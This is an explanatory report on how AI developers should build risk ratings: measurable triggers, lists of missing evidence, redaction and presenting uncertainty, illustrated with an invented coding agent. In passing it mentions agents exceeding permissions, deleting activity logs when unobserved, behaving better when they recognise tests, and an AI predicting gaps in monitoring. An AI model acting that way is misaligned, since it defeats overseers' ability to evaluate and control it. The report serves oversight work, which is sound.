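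This duty has gaps. The Code requires companies to define their risk tiers in measurable terms but doesn't require the same of these conditions, so a company might write only that its justification fails "if the model becomes much more capable". It allows a "reasonable amount of time" for the update, without setting a number of days. The public may never see the conditions, because the summary that companies publish has to describe only the results and the safeguards. The duty also covers only changes that would weaken the case for safety. That makes sense in a rule about when to stop relying on a safety argument, but a rating also needs triggers that could lower it.

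Samwald and colleagues use "trigger points" in a different sense, to mean the moments when a company runs a quick extra test, such as when more users get access. The invented company needs a trigger point of this kind for the day its agent gets access to payments, but it also has to decide in advance what test result would change the rating.

### Finding the questions that matter

A company can think of dozens of possible triggers, but most would hardly affect its rating. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, developed a method for finding the ones that matter. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events).

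Each interview lasted about an hour. The participant first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction (defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive) by 2100. The participant then named events that would substantially change this estimate, often one each for 2030, 2050 and 2070. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, in some cases given that an earlier event had happened. For each event, the participant estimated the chance of extinction if it occurred. The answers form a tree, in which each branch shows how the forecast would change after an event.

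The researchers turned these events into 75 questions precise enough for anyone to settle later. One is whether AI systems will disempower people in some country by 2030. The answer is yes if, for example, AI systems prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population for more than a year.

Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their forecast of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which is how much the answer would change a forecast on average. A question scores low if the event would be alarming but almost certainly won't happen, or if it is very likely but wouldn't change anyone's forecast.

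McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = .025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

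The best question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response, and even its answer would remove, on average, only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction. The answer to the best of the popular questions would remove less than 0.3%. A rater who names a single trigger for a catastrophic risk should therefore expect most of the uncertainty to remain after learning whether it occurred.

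The results are preliminary because only eight people took part, and they made some of the forecasts in a minute or less. They also had to predict how their own views would change, which people may do badly. The researchers suggest checking those predictions from 2030, when the first questions begin to resolve. The method is also expensive, so for most uses McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews, with only one or two questions taken from each.

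People also differ in what would change their ratings. The superforecasters, who were fairly sceptical about extinction, cared most about concrete harms, while the worried experts put more weight on AI capabilities and on whether researchers had aligned AI with human aims. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, on a related project, reports much the same split between sceptical and worried forecasters. The worried group would also become less worried if years passed without certain dangerous capabilities appearing, so it can be just as useful to learn that something hasn't happened. A panel that rates AI risk should ask each member separately what would change their mind. If it publishes only the triggers that everyone accepts, it may leave out the ones that would settle the disagreement.

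### A trigger for the coding agent

The invented company hires an outside tester to see whether the agent exceeds its permissions, for example by opening an account it has no right to use. Before the test, the raters estimate how likely the tester is to catch the agent doing this at each risk level. Their estimates, also invented, are 5% for a very low-risk agent, 10% for a low-risk one, 40% for a moderate-risk one and 80% for a high-risk one.

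| Level | Before the test | Chance of a finding at this level | After a finding | After a clean test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 25% | 5% | 7% | 29% |
| Low | 50% | 10% | 27% | 55% |
| Moderate | 20% | 40% | 44% | 15% |
| High | 5% | 80% | 22% | 1% |
| Overall chance of damage | 2.3% | | 8.0% | 0.98% |

To fill in the column for a finding, the raters multiply the percentages in the first two columns for each level. For "moderate" this gives 20% × 40%, or 8%. The other levels give 1.25%, 5% and 4%. The four numbers add up to 18.25%, which is the chance of a finding before anyone runs the test. Dividing each number by that total gives the new distribution, so "moderate" gets 8 ÷ 18.25, or 44%. The raters do the same for a clean test, using the chance that each type of agent would pass.

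A company that publishes the most likely level would raise its score from low to moderate after a finding and leave it at low after a clean test. The invented company sets its level from the overall chance of damage, so its score is already moderate. A finding would raise that chance from 2.3% to 8.0% but leave the score at moderate. A clean test would lower the chance to 0.98%, just low enough to reduce the score to low. The same test can therefore lead one company to raise its score or another to lower it, depending on the result, so each company has to state its rule.

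The fall to "low" also depends on a difference too small for the raters to defend. If the test caught a high-risk agent 75% of the time instead of 80%, the overall chance after a clean result would be about 1.1% and the score would stay at moderate. The raters could improve their estimates by running the same test on older agents with known records, or they could require a second clean test, with different tasks, before lowering the score.

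A change of level can also be worth less than it appears. The company has good reason to pay $100,000 a year for engineers' approvals now, and would still have good reason if the test found a problem. After a clean test, the expected damage is 0.98% of $10 million, or about $98,000, so dropping the approvals would save about $1,900 on balance. With an 82% chance of a clean result, the test is worth about $1,500 for this decision. If the test caught 90% of moderate-risk agents and every high-risk one, it would be worth about $50,000. The value of information in the conditional trees measures how far an answer moves a belief, but a company deciding what to buy also needs to know whether the belief would move far enough to change the purchase.

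### What makes a trigger useful

A useful trigger is observable, dated, sized and able to move the estimate in either direction. The company could publish this one:

> By 31 March, an outside tester will give the agent 200 tasks in a copy of a customer's system. If the agent uses any file or account outside its permissions, we will raise our estimate of the risk from 2.3% to about 8%. If it doesn't, we will lower the estimate to about 1% and order a second test before changing the level. We think there is an 18% chance that the agent will exceed its permissions.

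Companies can easily write triggers that nobody could observe. One example is "We will raise the rating if the agent develops harmful intentions", since no engineer can look up an agent's intentions. A better trigger would be that the agent deletes its activity records in a test where it has been told that nobody is watching. The company also needs a way to learn that the trigger has occurred. The invented company has no logs from customers, so "an incident in a customer's system" is a poor trigger until customers agree to report incidents.

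The date prevents the company from postponing the test every month to keep the rating at its present level. A missed deadline is itself informative, and the company should decide in advance what it will do if the test never takes place. The size prevents an argument about whether a result was bad enough, since "serious problems in testing" could mean one forbidden file or fifty.

Meeting some conditions for lowering a rating is only weak evidence that the risk is lower. Suppose the company promises to lower its agent's rating after a year without $10 million of damage. A high-risk agent would still have about a 70% chance of meeting that condition, and a moderate-risk agent would have a 97% chance. A year without such damage therefore lowers the overall chance of it only from 2.3% to about 1.8%, and the rating should stay at moderate. Passing an outside test would lower the chance much further,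 because a dangerous agent would probably fail.

Good news can lower an estimate only if bad news would have raised it. The average of the two possible estimates, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal the estimate before the test. For the outside test, that average is 0.18 × 8.0% + 0.82 × 0.98%, or about 2.2%. If the raters expect to lower their estimate whatever the tester finds, they should lower it now instead of paying for the test.

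A published level at either end of the scale can move in only one direction. Fitch Ratings (2025) rated Germany at the top of its scale, so it could name reasons for a downgrade but not for an upgrade. Similarly, a risk rated "very low" can't be rated any lower, but the estimate behind the rating can still fall, and raters can say what would make them more confident.

Publishing the 18% is useful too, because it lets readers judge whether the trigger is likely enough for the promise to matter. The company risks almost nothing by making a promise that depends on a one in 10,000 event. If raters give a damaging result a 95% chance, their present rating should already be close to what it would be after that result.

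### When a company moves the threshold

A company can write a good trigger and then change it when the agent gets close to it. Axios reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts". The reviewers found that the four companies had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds.

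Developers have good reasons to revise thresholds. They wrote the early ones before anyone knew which test results would predict harm, and the rapid change that Ziosi and colleagues describe can quickly make a sensible threshold outdated. A company that keeps a bad threshold might hold back a harmless model or release a dangerous one that passes an obsolete test. New knowledge can also justify a stricter threshold. The EU's Code requires companies to keep their safety frameworks up to date and reassess them at least once a year after releasing a model.

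This argument supports changing a threshold that measures danger badly. It gives much less support to weakening the response, which is what the reviewers objected to. A company that learns its hacking test is too easy has a reason to write a harder one, but it hasn't learned that a pause would be unnecessary if a model became truly dangerous. A developer can still defend dropping the pause, for example by arguing that less careful rivals would take the lead, but it should present that as an argument about competition.

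AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* praises the Code for making companies decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable, instead of using their discretion around the time of release. Companies can still change their frameworks later, but they must record how and why, with a version number and a date, which makes a convenient change easier to spot.

If a company changes a trigger after seeing a test result, outsiders can ask whether it would have made the same change after the opposite result. Suppose the tester reports that the coding agent opened one file outside its permissions, and the file turns out to be a public help page. The engineers argue that the trigger should count only files containing customer data. They may well be right, but they probably wouldn't have suggested this if the agent had stayed within its permissions.

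The company should therefore apply the trigger as written, report the finding and raise its estimate to 8%. It can then publish the engineers' argument and ask the tester to judge it within two weeks. If the tester agrees that opening the file was harmless, the raters can lower the estimate again and publish the reason, and the narrower trigger can apply from the next test. This procedure will cause some false alarms, but each one leads to only two weeks of extra caution. If customers see the company rewrite a trigger after a bad result, they have little reason to trust the next trigger.

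## Listing missing information

The invented company could promise to revise its coding agent's rating after an outside test only because its raters had noticed that no outsider had tested the agent. Publishing a list of missing information shows readers what evidence the raters lacked and helps the company decide what to find out next.

### Why information is missing

Evidence can be missing for at least six reasons, and the reason affects what the raters should do with the score.

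| Cause | Example for the coding agent | What it implies for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has measured it | No outsider has tested the agent | Rely on the other evidence and lower the confidence |
| Somebody measured it but hasn't disclosed the result | The supplier of the AI model inside the agent tested it for destructive commands and published nothing | Expect a worse result than usual if the supplier gains from good news |
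| Somebody redacted it | The supplier blacked out two pages of its security audit | Find out whether an independent reader has seen the pages |
| It is out of date | The 400 test tasks used an earlier version of the agent | Start from the old result and allow for what has changed |
| Present methods can't measure it | Nobody can reliably tell whether the agent behaves better when it recognises a test | Make a similar allowance for every comparable agent |
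| Nobody knows that it is missing | None that the raters could name | Keep a general allowance for surprises |

A missing test can affect a risk rating and a grade for safety practice differently. If nobody has run an easy and obvious test, the raters know no more about the danger than before, so they should keep their risk estimate but lower their confidence in it. They should also lower the company's grade for safety practice, because careful companies run such tests.

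An undisclosed result is more worrying when the people who hold it choose what to publish. Suppose suppliers publish 90% of their good test results and 30% of their bad ones, and 20% of all results are bad. Out of 1,000 results, they withhold 80 good ones and 140 bad ones, so a withheld result has a 64% chance of being bad. But a customer who refuses to share logs with anyone for privacy reasons would do so whatever the logs contained, so the refusal gives the raters no reason to change their estimate.

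Evidence goes out of date quickly when developers keep changing their models. According to thezvi, Anthropic reviews a new model before its staff use it widely, but the evidence comes mostly or entirely from older versions saved during training. Old results are still useful if the raters know what has changed since. If engineers have given the coding agent access to payments since its last test, the old risk estimate is probably too low.

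Some information will stay missing however much a company spends. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists among the limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would produce reassuring results. Every developer faces this problem, so allowing for it similarly in every model would raise all the risk estimates without changing the ranking much.

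### What regulators require for medicines and credit ratings

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the European Union has to submit a risk management plan. The plan sorts safety concerns into important identified risks, important potential risks and "missing information". The last category is for patients or uses that the evidence doesn't yet cover well. The first plan for Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine, in December 2020, listed use in pregnancy, use in people with weakened immune systems and long-term safety as missing information.

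Under the European Medicines Agency's guidance, a company should list a group of patients only if it has a scientific reason to think the medicine's safety might be different for them, not merely because its trials excluded them. This keeps the list short enough to use, but it also leaves out any group that nobody yet has a reason to worry about. The plan describes any extra studies the company will run to fill the gaps, with milestones and due dates. When a study fills a gap, the company can remove the entry or reclassify it as a risk.

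In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17g-7 (*§ 240.17g-7 Disclosure requirements* in the Code of Federal Regulations) requires credit-rating agencies to publish the limits of their data with each rating. Whenever a registered agency issues, changes or reaffirms a rating, it must publish a form with this information in the same manner as the rating and make it available to the same people. This is sensible because readers easily overlook facts they aren't shown.

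On the form, the agency must disclose "the types of risks excluded from the credit rating", any "limits on the scope of historical data", and any limits on its access to information that "would have better informed the credit rating". In another item, the agency compares the overall quality of its information with what it had when it rated similar borrowers. An AI rater could easily make the same kind of comparison, for instance by writing "We had much less evidence about this agent than about the four others we have rated."

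The agency must also name the five assumptions that would affect the rating most if they were false, and use examples to show the effect of each. An unchecked assumption is a guess that raters use in place of missing information. The invented company assumes that its engineers properly read the changes they approve. It earlier estimated the chance of harm at 2% with their review and 12% without it, so if they approve changes without reading them, the risk could be high instead of moderate.

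The American rule requires an agency to disclose that its data were limited, but not to say who could supply better data or when. It also requires the agency to show the effect of a false assumption but not of a missing document, so the agency could use the same stock sentence about data quality for every borrower. The European plan, which includes due dates, partly avoids this weakness. A useful list for an AI rating would combine those due dates with the effects shown in the American form.

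### How to score a gap

Suppose a scorecard rates two companies' safety practices on ten items, each from 0 (worst) to 4 (best). Company A discloses seven items and averages 3 on them. Company B discloses all ten and averages 2.5. Averaging assumes that the steps between scores are equal, but even if they are, the ranking depends on how the raters treat A's three undisclosed items.

| Rule | Company A | Company B | Company ahead |
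|---|---|---|---|
| Count each gap as zero | 21 ÷ 10 = 2.1 | 2.5 | B |
| Leave the gaps out | 21 ÷ 7 = 3.0 | 2.5 | A |
| Impute (fill each gap with an estimate), here 2 | (21 + 6) ÷ 10 = 2.7 | 2.5 | A |
| Assume the worst | 21 ÷ 10 = 2.1 | 2.5 | B |
| Give a range | 2.1 to 3.3 | 2.5 | Undecided |

Counting a gap as zero and assuming the worst give the same result here only because zero is the worst score. If the scale ran from 1 to 4, the worst case for A would be (21 + 3) ÷ 10, or 2.4. On a scale of danger, zero would be the safest score, so counting a gap as zero would assume the best. For example, a scorecard that counted harmful findings and recorded a skipped test as zero would give a perfect result to a company that tested nothing.

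If raters leave undisclosed items out of the average, they assume that those items are as good as the disclosed ones. They also reward companies for hiding bad results. If three of company B's items score 1, B could withhold them and, without changing its practices, raise its average from 2.5 to 22 ÷ 7, or about 3.1, which would put it ahead of A.

Imputed scores depend on the estimates raters choose. Raters might use other companies' average on the same items, which is reasonable if the gaps are unrelated to the quality of the practice. A reader can check how much this choice matters by finding the score at which the ranking changes. Company A has 21 points and needs 25 to match B, so its three hidden items would have to average more than 4 ÷ 3, or about 1.33, to put it ahead.

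The range from 2.1 to 3.3 covers every possible score for A, but it isn't much help to a customer choosing between A and B. Knowing why A withheld the items can narrow the range. If A withholds only the items on which it scores 0 or 1, its true average is at most 2.4, so B's average is higher whatever A's exact scores on those items are.

For a scorecard of safety practices, zero is a fair default for anything a company could have disclosed easily and safely but didn't. It removes the reward for hiding bad results and gives companies a reason to answer. The scorecard should print the range beside the score so that readers can see how many points the company lost by not answering. Raters estimating a danger should avoid all the fixed rules and say how likely they think each possible value is, as the invented company did with its distribution over levels.

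### Silence in two AI scorecards

The AI Safety Index shows how hard it is to interpret a company's failure to reply. The Future of Life Institute sent its survey to the nine companies on 20 April 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't. It was the first time since the first edition that xAI hadn't replied. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said it had contacted Mistral "many, many times", according to an AFP report carried by NDTV.

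The five companies that replied took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but a reply can also raise a grade directly. The survey covers matters that companies rarely publish, such as protection for whistleblowers, so reviewers have more to credit when a company answers. Taking part is also one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If the reviewers weighed those ten equally, a difference of one letter grade on that indicator would change the overall score by 1/60, or about 0.017, which is more than Z.ai's 0.01 lead over Alibaba Cloud.

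The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. For example, it found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and recommended that the company build a substantial one. xAI may have no such team, or may not have described the one it has. A public grade gives xAI a good reason to clarify this, but until it does, the finding is less certain than one based on documents.

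The institute also can't verify what companies disclose, so it has to assume that their official reports are true. It can't assess some important practices, such as spending to stop thieves from copying a model, because companies seldom publish the details. It looks at how companies assess cybersecurity risks instead. Leaving a practice out for all nine companies is fairer than leaving it out for one, but a company could still get a good grade while guarding its models badly.

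Missing information is easier to score when the scorecard rates disclosure itself. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, checked what 13 AI developers disclosed about their main models on 100 indicators, ranging from training data to incidents of misuse. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A company that discloses nothing about an indicator gets no point for it, which is correct because the index measures openness. But the score is a poor guide to safety. DeepSeek was in the middle group for transparency but got an F in the Safety Index.

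The average transparency score had been 58 in 2024. Some of the fall may come from the researchers' new indicators and from companies they hadn't scored before. But Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, so the new companies can't account for all of it. Some companies also stopped publishing information. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, so a rater who wanted those numbers would have to rely on old ones.

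The results also depend on who gathers the information. Wan and colleagues asked companies to submit their own transparency reports, and gathered the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. This may be because more open companies are more willing to write a report, but outsiders may also miss information that an employee could easily find.

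Asking companies directly can fill many gaps. When the researchers first requested reports, in 2024, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some of it was harmless, as when several companies clarified that they used no human workers to create training data. A rater who had assumed the worst about how such workers were paid would have been wrong.

No company in the 2025 edition adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model. A model that has seen the answers can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. Giving every company zero for this doesn't affect the ranking, but anyone who uses the companies' test results in a risk rating should have less confidence in those results.

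### A gap that nobody had listed

Raters can't list missing information if they don't know it's missing. In February 2026, Anthropic didn't know that contractors were using its models without biological filters. When it later found out, it raised one of its ratings to "low". The lapse lasted eleven months and covered about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* gives the revised rating as low but not negligible.

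Anthropic also concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Thezvi agrees that this is the right concern. Finding one such issue is evidence about the whole process of checking safeguards, so it should reduce confidence in other ratings that depend on that process.

Raters can use their past ratings to estimate how much to allow for surprises. Suppose the invented company has rated 20 agents and later raised three of the ratings because of something nobody had listed. It could start with a 15% chance of another such surprise. If these discoveries typically raised the chance of damage to 6%, the new agent's estimate would rise from 2.3% to 0.85 × 2.3% + 0.15 × 6%, or about 2.9%. The raters should make this adjustment only if they haven't already allowed for surprises in the 5% chance they give to "high".

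Listing assumptions can also reveal hidden gaps. If a risk report says "We assume that the filters run on all traffic, and we last checked this in January", a colleague who knows of an exception can correct it, and an auditor can see which assumptions nobody has checked recently. Listing assumptions won't catch every gap, because people leave out assumptions that seem too obvious to write down.

### When to redact

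The public version of a report should leave out some information, such as details that might help an attacker get past a safeguard or reveal a customer's private data. Outside critics face the same problem. Thezvi doubts one of Anthropic's claims about deliberately engineered misalignment, but writes that he doesn't "especially want to go into details in public". A list of gaps can itself be dangerous if it shows what isn't monitored. Thezvi notes that an AI system with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some places Anthropic's monitoring doesn't cover.

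A company can also use redactions to hide something embarrassing. Anthropic had its own model, Mythos 5, review the misalignment chapter of the August report with access to internal messages and documents. According to The Next Web, the model's review described a fully redacted incident as one of the most informative about how well Anthropic's models are aligned. It argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair. A review by the company's own model isn't independent, but Anthropic had little to gain from publishing this criticism, which makes it more believable.

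Readers can at least allow for a redaction if they know it is there. The contents list of Anthropic's February report includes the entry "[Appendix redacted]", so readers know that an appendix is missing but not what it covers. A short description of its subject and the reason for the redaction would help them judge whether the missing material could affect the rating.

An independent reviewer with access to the full text can tell the public whether the redacted material would change the rating, without revealing that material. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers had five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to mark each conclusion that relied on nonpublic evidence. A reviewer in this position can write, for example, "We have read the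 redacted passages and would choose the same level."

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact Jurkovic and colleagues' October 2026 review of its misalignment chapter. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say their conclusions didn't change during the publication process, which is reassuring about that review. But if companies can veto reviews, the public may see mostly the favourable ones, just as it sees mostly the good test results when suppliers choose what to publish. A company could avoid this suspicion by giving up its veto over the conclusions and keeping only the right to remove dangerous details.

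A company can reasonably redact text if it marks each cut, gives the reason, and lets an outsider with no stake in the result check whether the missing text would change the risk level. Without that check, raters should treat a redacted passage much like any other undisclosed result, and give more weight to the possibility that it contains bad news if the company had an obvious reason to hide such news.

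### Writing the entries

Each entry should state what information is missing, why it is missing, how far and in which direction it could move the score, who could supply it, and by when. The invented company currently estimates a 2.3% chance that its new agent will cause $10 million of damage within 12 months, which falls in the "moderate" range of 1% to 10%. Its list of missing information might look like this.

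| What is missing | Why | Estimate after good news | Estimate after bad news | Who could supply it, and by when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outside test of whether the agent exceeds its permissions | Nobody has run one | 0.98% | 8.0% | Outside tester, 31 March |
| Logs of what the agent does for customers | Customers haven't disclosed them | 0.8% | 6.7% | Three largest customers, 30 April |
| Whether the agent behaves better when it recognises a test | Present methods can't settle it | 2.0% | 5.0% | Nobody yet; look for new methods in a year |
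| Tests of the latest version | The 400 tasks used an earlier version | 1.8% | 3.5% | The company's engineers, one week |
| Two pages of the supplier's security audit | The supplier redacted them | 2.2% | 2.6% | The supplier's auditor, 28 February |

The company orders the entries by how far they could move the estimate from 2.3%. The outside test comes first because a bad result would add 5.7 percentage points. If the company had put the gaps that are easiest to fill first, a busy manager might have spent her time on the redacted audit, which could hardly change the estimate.

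As with the outside test, the weighted average of the two estimates in each row should equal the present estimate. For the third row, a 10% chance of bad news gives 0.9 × 2.0% + 0.1 × 5.0%, or 2.3%. If the raters thought bad news was 50% likely, the average would be 3.5%, and they should raise the present estimate or reconsider the two outcomes.

Only the first two gaps could change the level by themselves, since a favorable finding on either could bring the estimate below 1%. The company has already decided to order a second test before acting on a result as close to the boundary as 0.98%. The customers' logs could bring the estimate down to 0.8%, so they are worth requesting now, even if some customers refuse.

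The list will never be complete, and a very long one can hide the important gaps. The company could follow the European rule for medicines and include only gaps it has reason to think might matter. It should also close any gap it can before publication instead of listing it. Its engineers need only a week to test the latest version, so they should run the tests and report the result.

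## Presenting the rating to readers

The hypothetical company now has a level, reasons, a confidence rating, triggers and a list of missing information. A manager may spend only two minutes reading all this, and a customer may see only a journalist's summary. Psychologists have tested how people read similar statements, mostly about climate, health and intelligence analysis. The company can use their experiments to decide what to publish.

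### Words, numbers or both

In the IPCC's climate reports, "very likely" means a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" means one below 10%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand these words as the IPCC intends. In the study, 223 volunteers read 13 sentences based on the 2007 report and said what probability they thought the IPCC had in mind. One group got no definitions, and another could click a button to open the IPCC's table of definitions. A third group saw the IPCC's percentage range beside each word, and a fourth saw a narrower range within it.

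When the sentences didn't include percentages, 53% of readers' best estimates fell outside the IPCC's range for the word, compared with 41% when they did. People read the words as less extreme than the IPCC meant them. For "very unlikely", the median answer was 33% without percentages and 17% with them, both well above the IPCC's upper limit of 10%. The researchers had reworded four sentences, which left some with confusing double negatives. These probably don't explain the result, because the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same word.

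*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later study that found the same pattern beyond one American university, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the IPCC's probability words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University. Putting percentages beside the words brought people's answers closer to the IPCC's definitions and made them more alike across languages.

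Part of the problem is that the IPCC's definitions don't match ordinary speech. Budescu and three colleagues worked out new boundaries from the way Americans use the words, then checked them against answers from Australia and Britain. About 40% of the answers fitted the new boundaries, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. The invented company has the same problem, since it calls a 2% chance "moderate", and a customer who sees only that word may well imagine a much higher chance.

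Neither of those experiments included a group that saw percentages alone, but *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) did. Its 1,202 participants, from Canada and the United States, read an invented intelligence forecast about 1,000 civilians in danger. The forecast used NATO's scale, on which "unlikely" means 10% to 40% and "likely" means 60% to 90%. The table below covers the participants who saw this scale with its percentages before reading the forecast.

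| What the forecast contained | Best estimates within NATO's range | Answers of about 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 39.9% | 37.2% |
| Word and percentages | 69.0% | 9.0% |
| Percentages only | 69.2% | 5.8% |

In the word-only group, the median answer was about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". Only about half of the participants looked at the scale again before answering. Those in the word-only group who did look gave better answers, but they still did worse than people whose forecasts included percentages. A company should therefore print the percentages next to the word every time rather than rely on definitions in an appendix.

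The evidence is mixed on whether adding the word to the percentage helps. Mandel and Irwin found no benefit. They also describe an experiment by Knapp and colleagues on the risks of a cancer treatment, where people overestimated the risk more when they read "common" with "up to 1 in 10" than when they read the number alone. Budescu and colleagues recommend using both, partly because some readers prefer words and others prefer numbers. The invented company has another reason to keep the word, since its rules for action depend on the level. It should print both and give the percentage at least as much prominence. But none of these experiments tested chances as small as 1%, so the company can't assume that its readers will do as well as NATO's.

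Outsiders have another reason to ask for numbers, which is that a developer rating its own product has a motive to persuade. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024) found in two experiments that people strategically use words to describe numerical estimates when they want to persuade. In one experiment, academic researchers described the results of economics papers to government policymakers.

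Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that numbers, compared with words, helped a forecaster's credibility when an event happened despite a low forecast, but hurt it when the low forecast turned out to be right. For high forecasts, the format made no difference. The coding agent probably won't cause $10 million of damage during the year, so the company might look slightly more credible afterwards if it had used only words. It should still print the percentage, because customers need to understand the estimate now.

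### Does admitting uncertainty lower trust?

The company's managers might worry that customers will stop trusting a rating that comes with an admission of doubt. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, that tested this worry. In the first, some participants read that about 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of the range, others read that there was some uncertainty and the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Other participants read similar texts about tigers or global temperature.

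Across the three topics, average trust in the number was 4.52 out of 7 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with the vague caveat. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. In the pooled data from all four experiments, the range did lower trust in the number, by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the caveat. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number, while the caveat lowered that trust slightly.

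The researchers then ran an experiment on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment answered questions. Some had read that the rate was an estimated 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". They considered the figure less certain than readers who saw no range did, but trusted it and the statisticians about as much.

A risk rating is about the future, and people might be less accepting of uncertainty in a forecast than in a current statistic. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested this possibility by showing 2,309 people in the UK a projection of daily COVID-19 deaths. Some saw only the estimate of 591 deaths a day, while others also saw a range from 371 to 1,081. The range didn't significantly change trust in the number or in the people behind it. In a larger study of 10,519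 people in 12 countries, which used a current statistic, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of 7 and had no significant effect on trust in the source. A vague caveat lowered trust in both the number and the source.

Other research is less reassuring. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths reported less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review article, describes earlier work on ranges for environmental health risks, in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence and 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

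On balance, giving a range reduces readers' trust only a little, while a vague caveat reduces it more and tells them less. The company should replace "there is some uncertainty" with "probably between 1% and 4%". However, it shouldn't try to keep every reader's trust, because a rating that depends on 400 tests by the agent's own makers deserves less trust than one based on a year of outside study. A customer who trusts the rating less after learning this has understood the card correctly.

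### When low confidence sounds like low risk

Readers can also mistake the quality of the evidence for the size of the risk. *The effects of quality of evidence communication* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in which 2,140 Americans saw a graphic about how well eye protection reduces the spread of COVID-19. Participants who were told that the quality of the evidence was "low" trusted the graphic less (by 0.25 standard deviations) than those who were told nothing about the quality. They also judged eye protection to be less effective (by 0.19 standard deviations), although the graphic gave them no new information about the size of the effect.

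This may not be a mistake. Someone who doubted that glasses stop a virus could sensibly doubt it again after learning that the evidence was poor. But the same habit could mislead readers of a risk rating. If they treat "low confidence" as a reason to lower their estimate of the danger, they will think the coding agent is safer because nobody has tested it properly.

The same kind of label can also affect people's decisions. In trials in Norway and the United States, *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* tested several ways of reporting how certain researchers were that wearing glasses protects against COVID-19. Reporting the uncertainty made people less likely to say they would wear glasses. Adding a margin of error to plain language lowered trust in Norway, but the effect in the United States was smaller and not statistically significant.

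These trials don't directly test whether people confuse confidence with likelihood, and direct evidence is scarce, but there are signs that experts do. *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment* describes persistent confusion among authors and readers of IPCC reports about how the two scales relate. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high*, an article about standards of proof, treats "medium confidence" as broadly equivalent to "more likely than not", although the IPCC tells its authors not to interpret confidence as a probability. If specialists combine the two, we shouldn't expect a customer to keep them apart without help.

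The company should therefore give confidence its own sentence, as intelligence analysts must, and say what the confidence refers to. Readers can easily misread "low confidence" alone, but are much less likely to misread "We have low confidence in this estimate, so the risk could be higher or lower than 2%." The next sentence should give the reason. Budescu and colleagues recommend naming the source of the uncertainty, such as too little data or unreliable measurements, and saying whether more research could reduce it.

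### Facts that readers don't miss

People tend to judge by the information they are given and overlook what is missing, which psychologists call omission neglect. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each would be the cause. People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw a diagram that left out three of the main causes, including faults in the ignition system. This group should have attributed about 47% of failures to "all other problems", which now included the missing causes, but they attributed only 14%. Experienced mechanics made much the same mistake.

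David Sanbonmatsu, Frank Kardes and their colleagues studied omission neglect in shoppers. People who read a short, favourable description of a product often formed strong opinions of it, even when the description left out important features. Their opinions became more moderate if something drew attention to the gap, such as a direct statement that information was missing or a comparison with a product that had a fuller description. Thinking about which features mattered before reading the description also helped.

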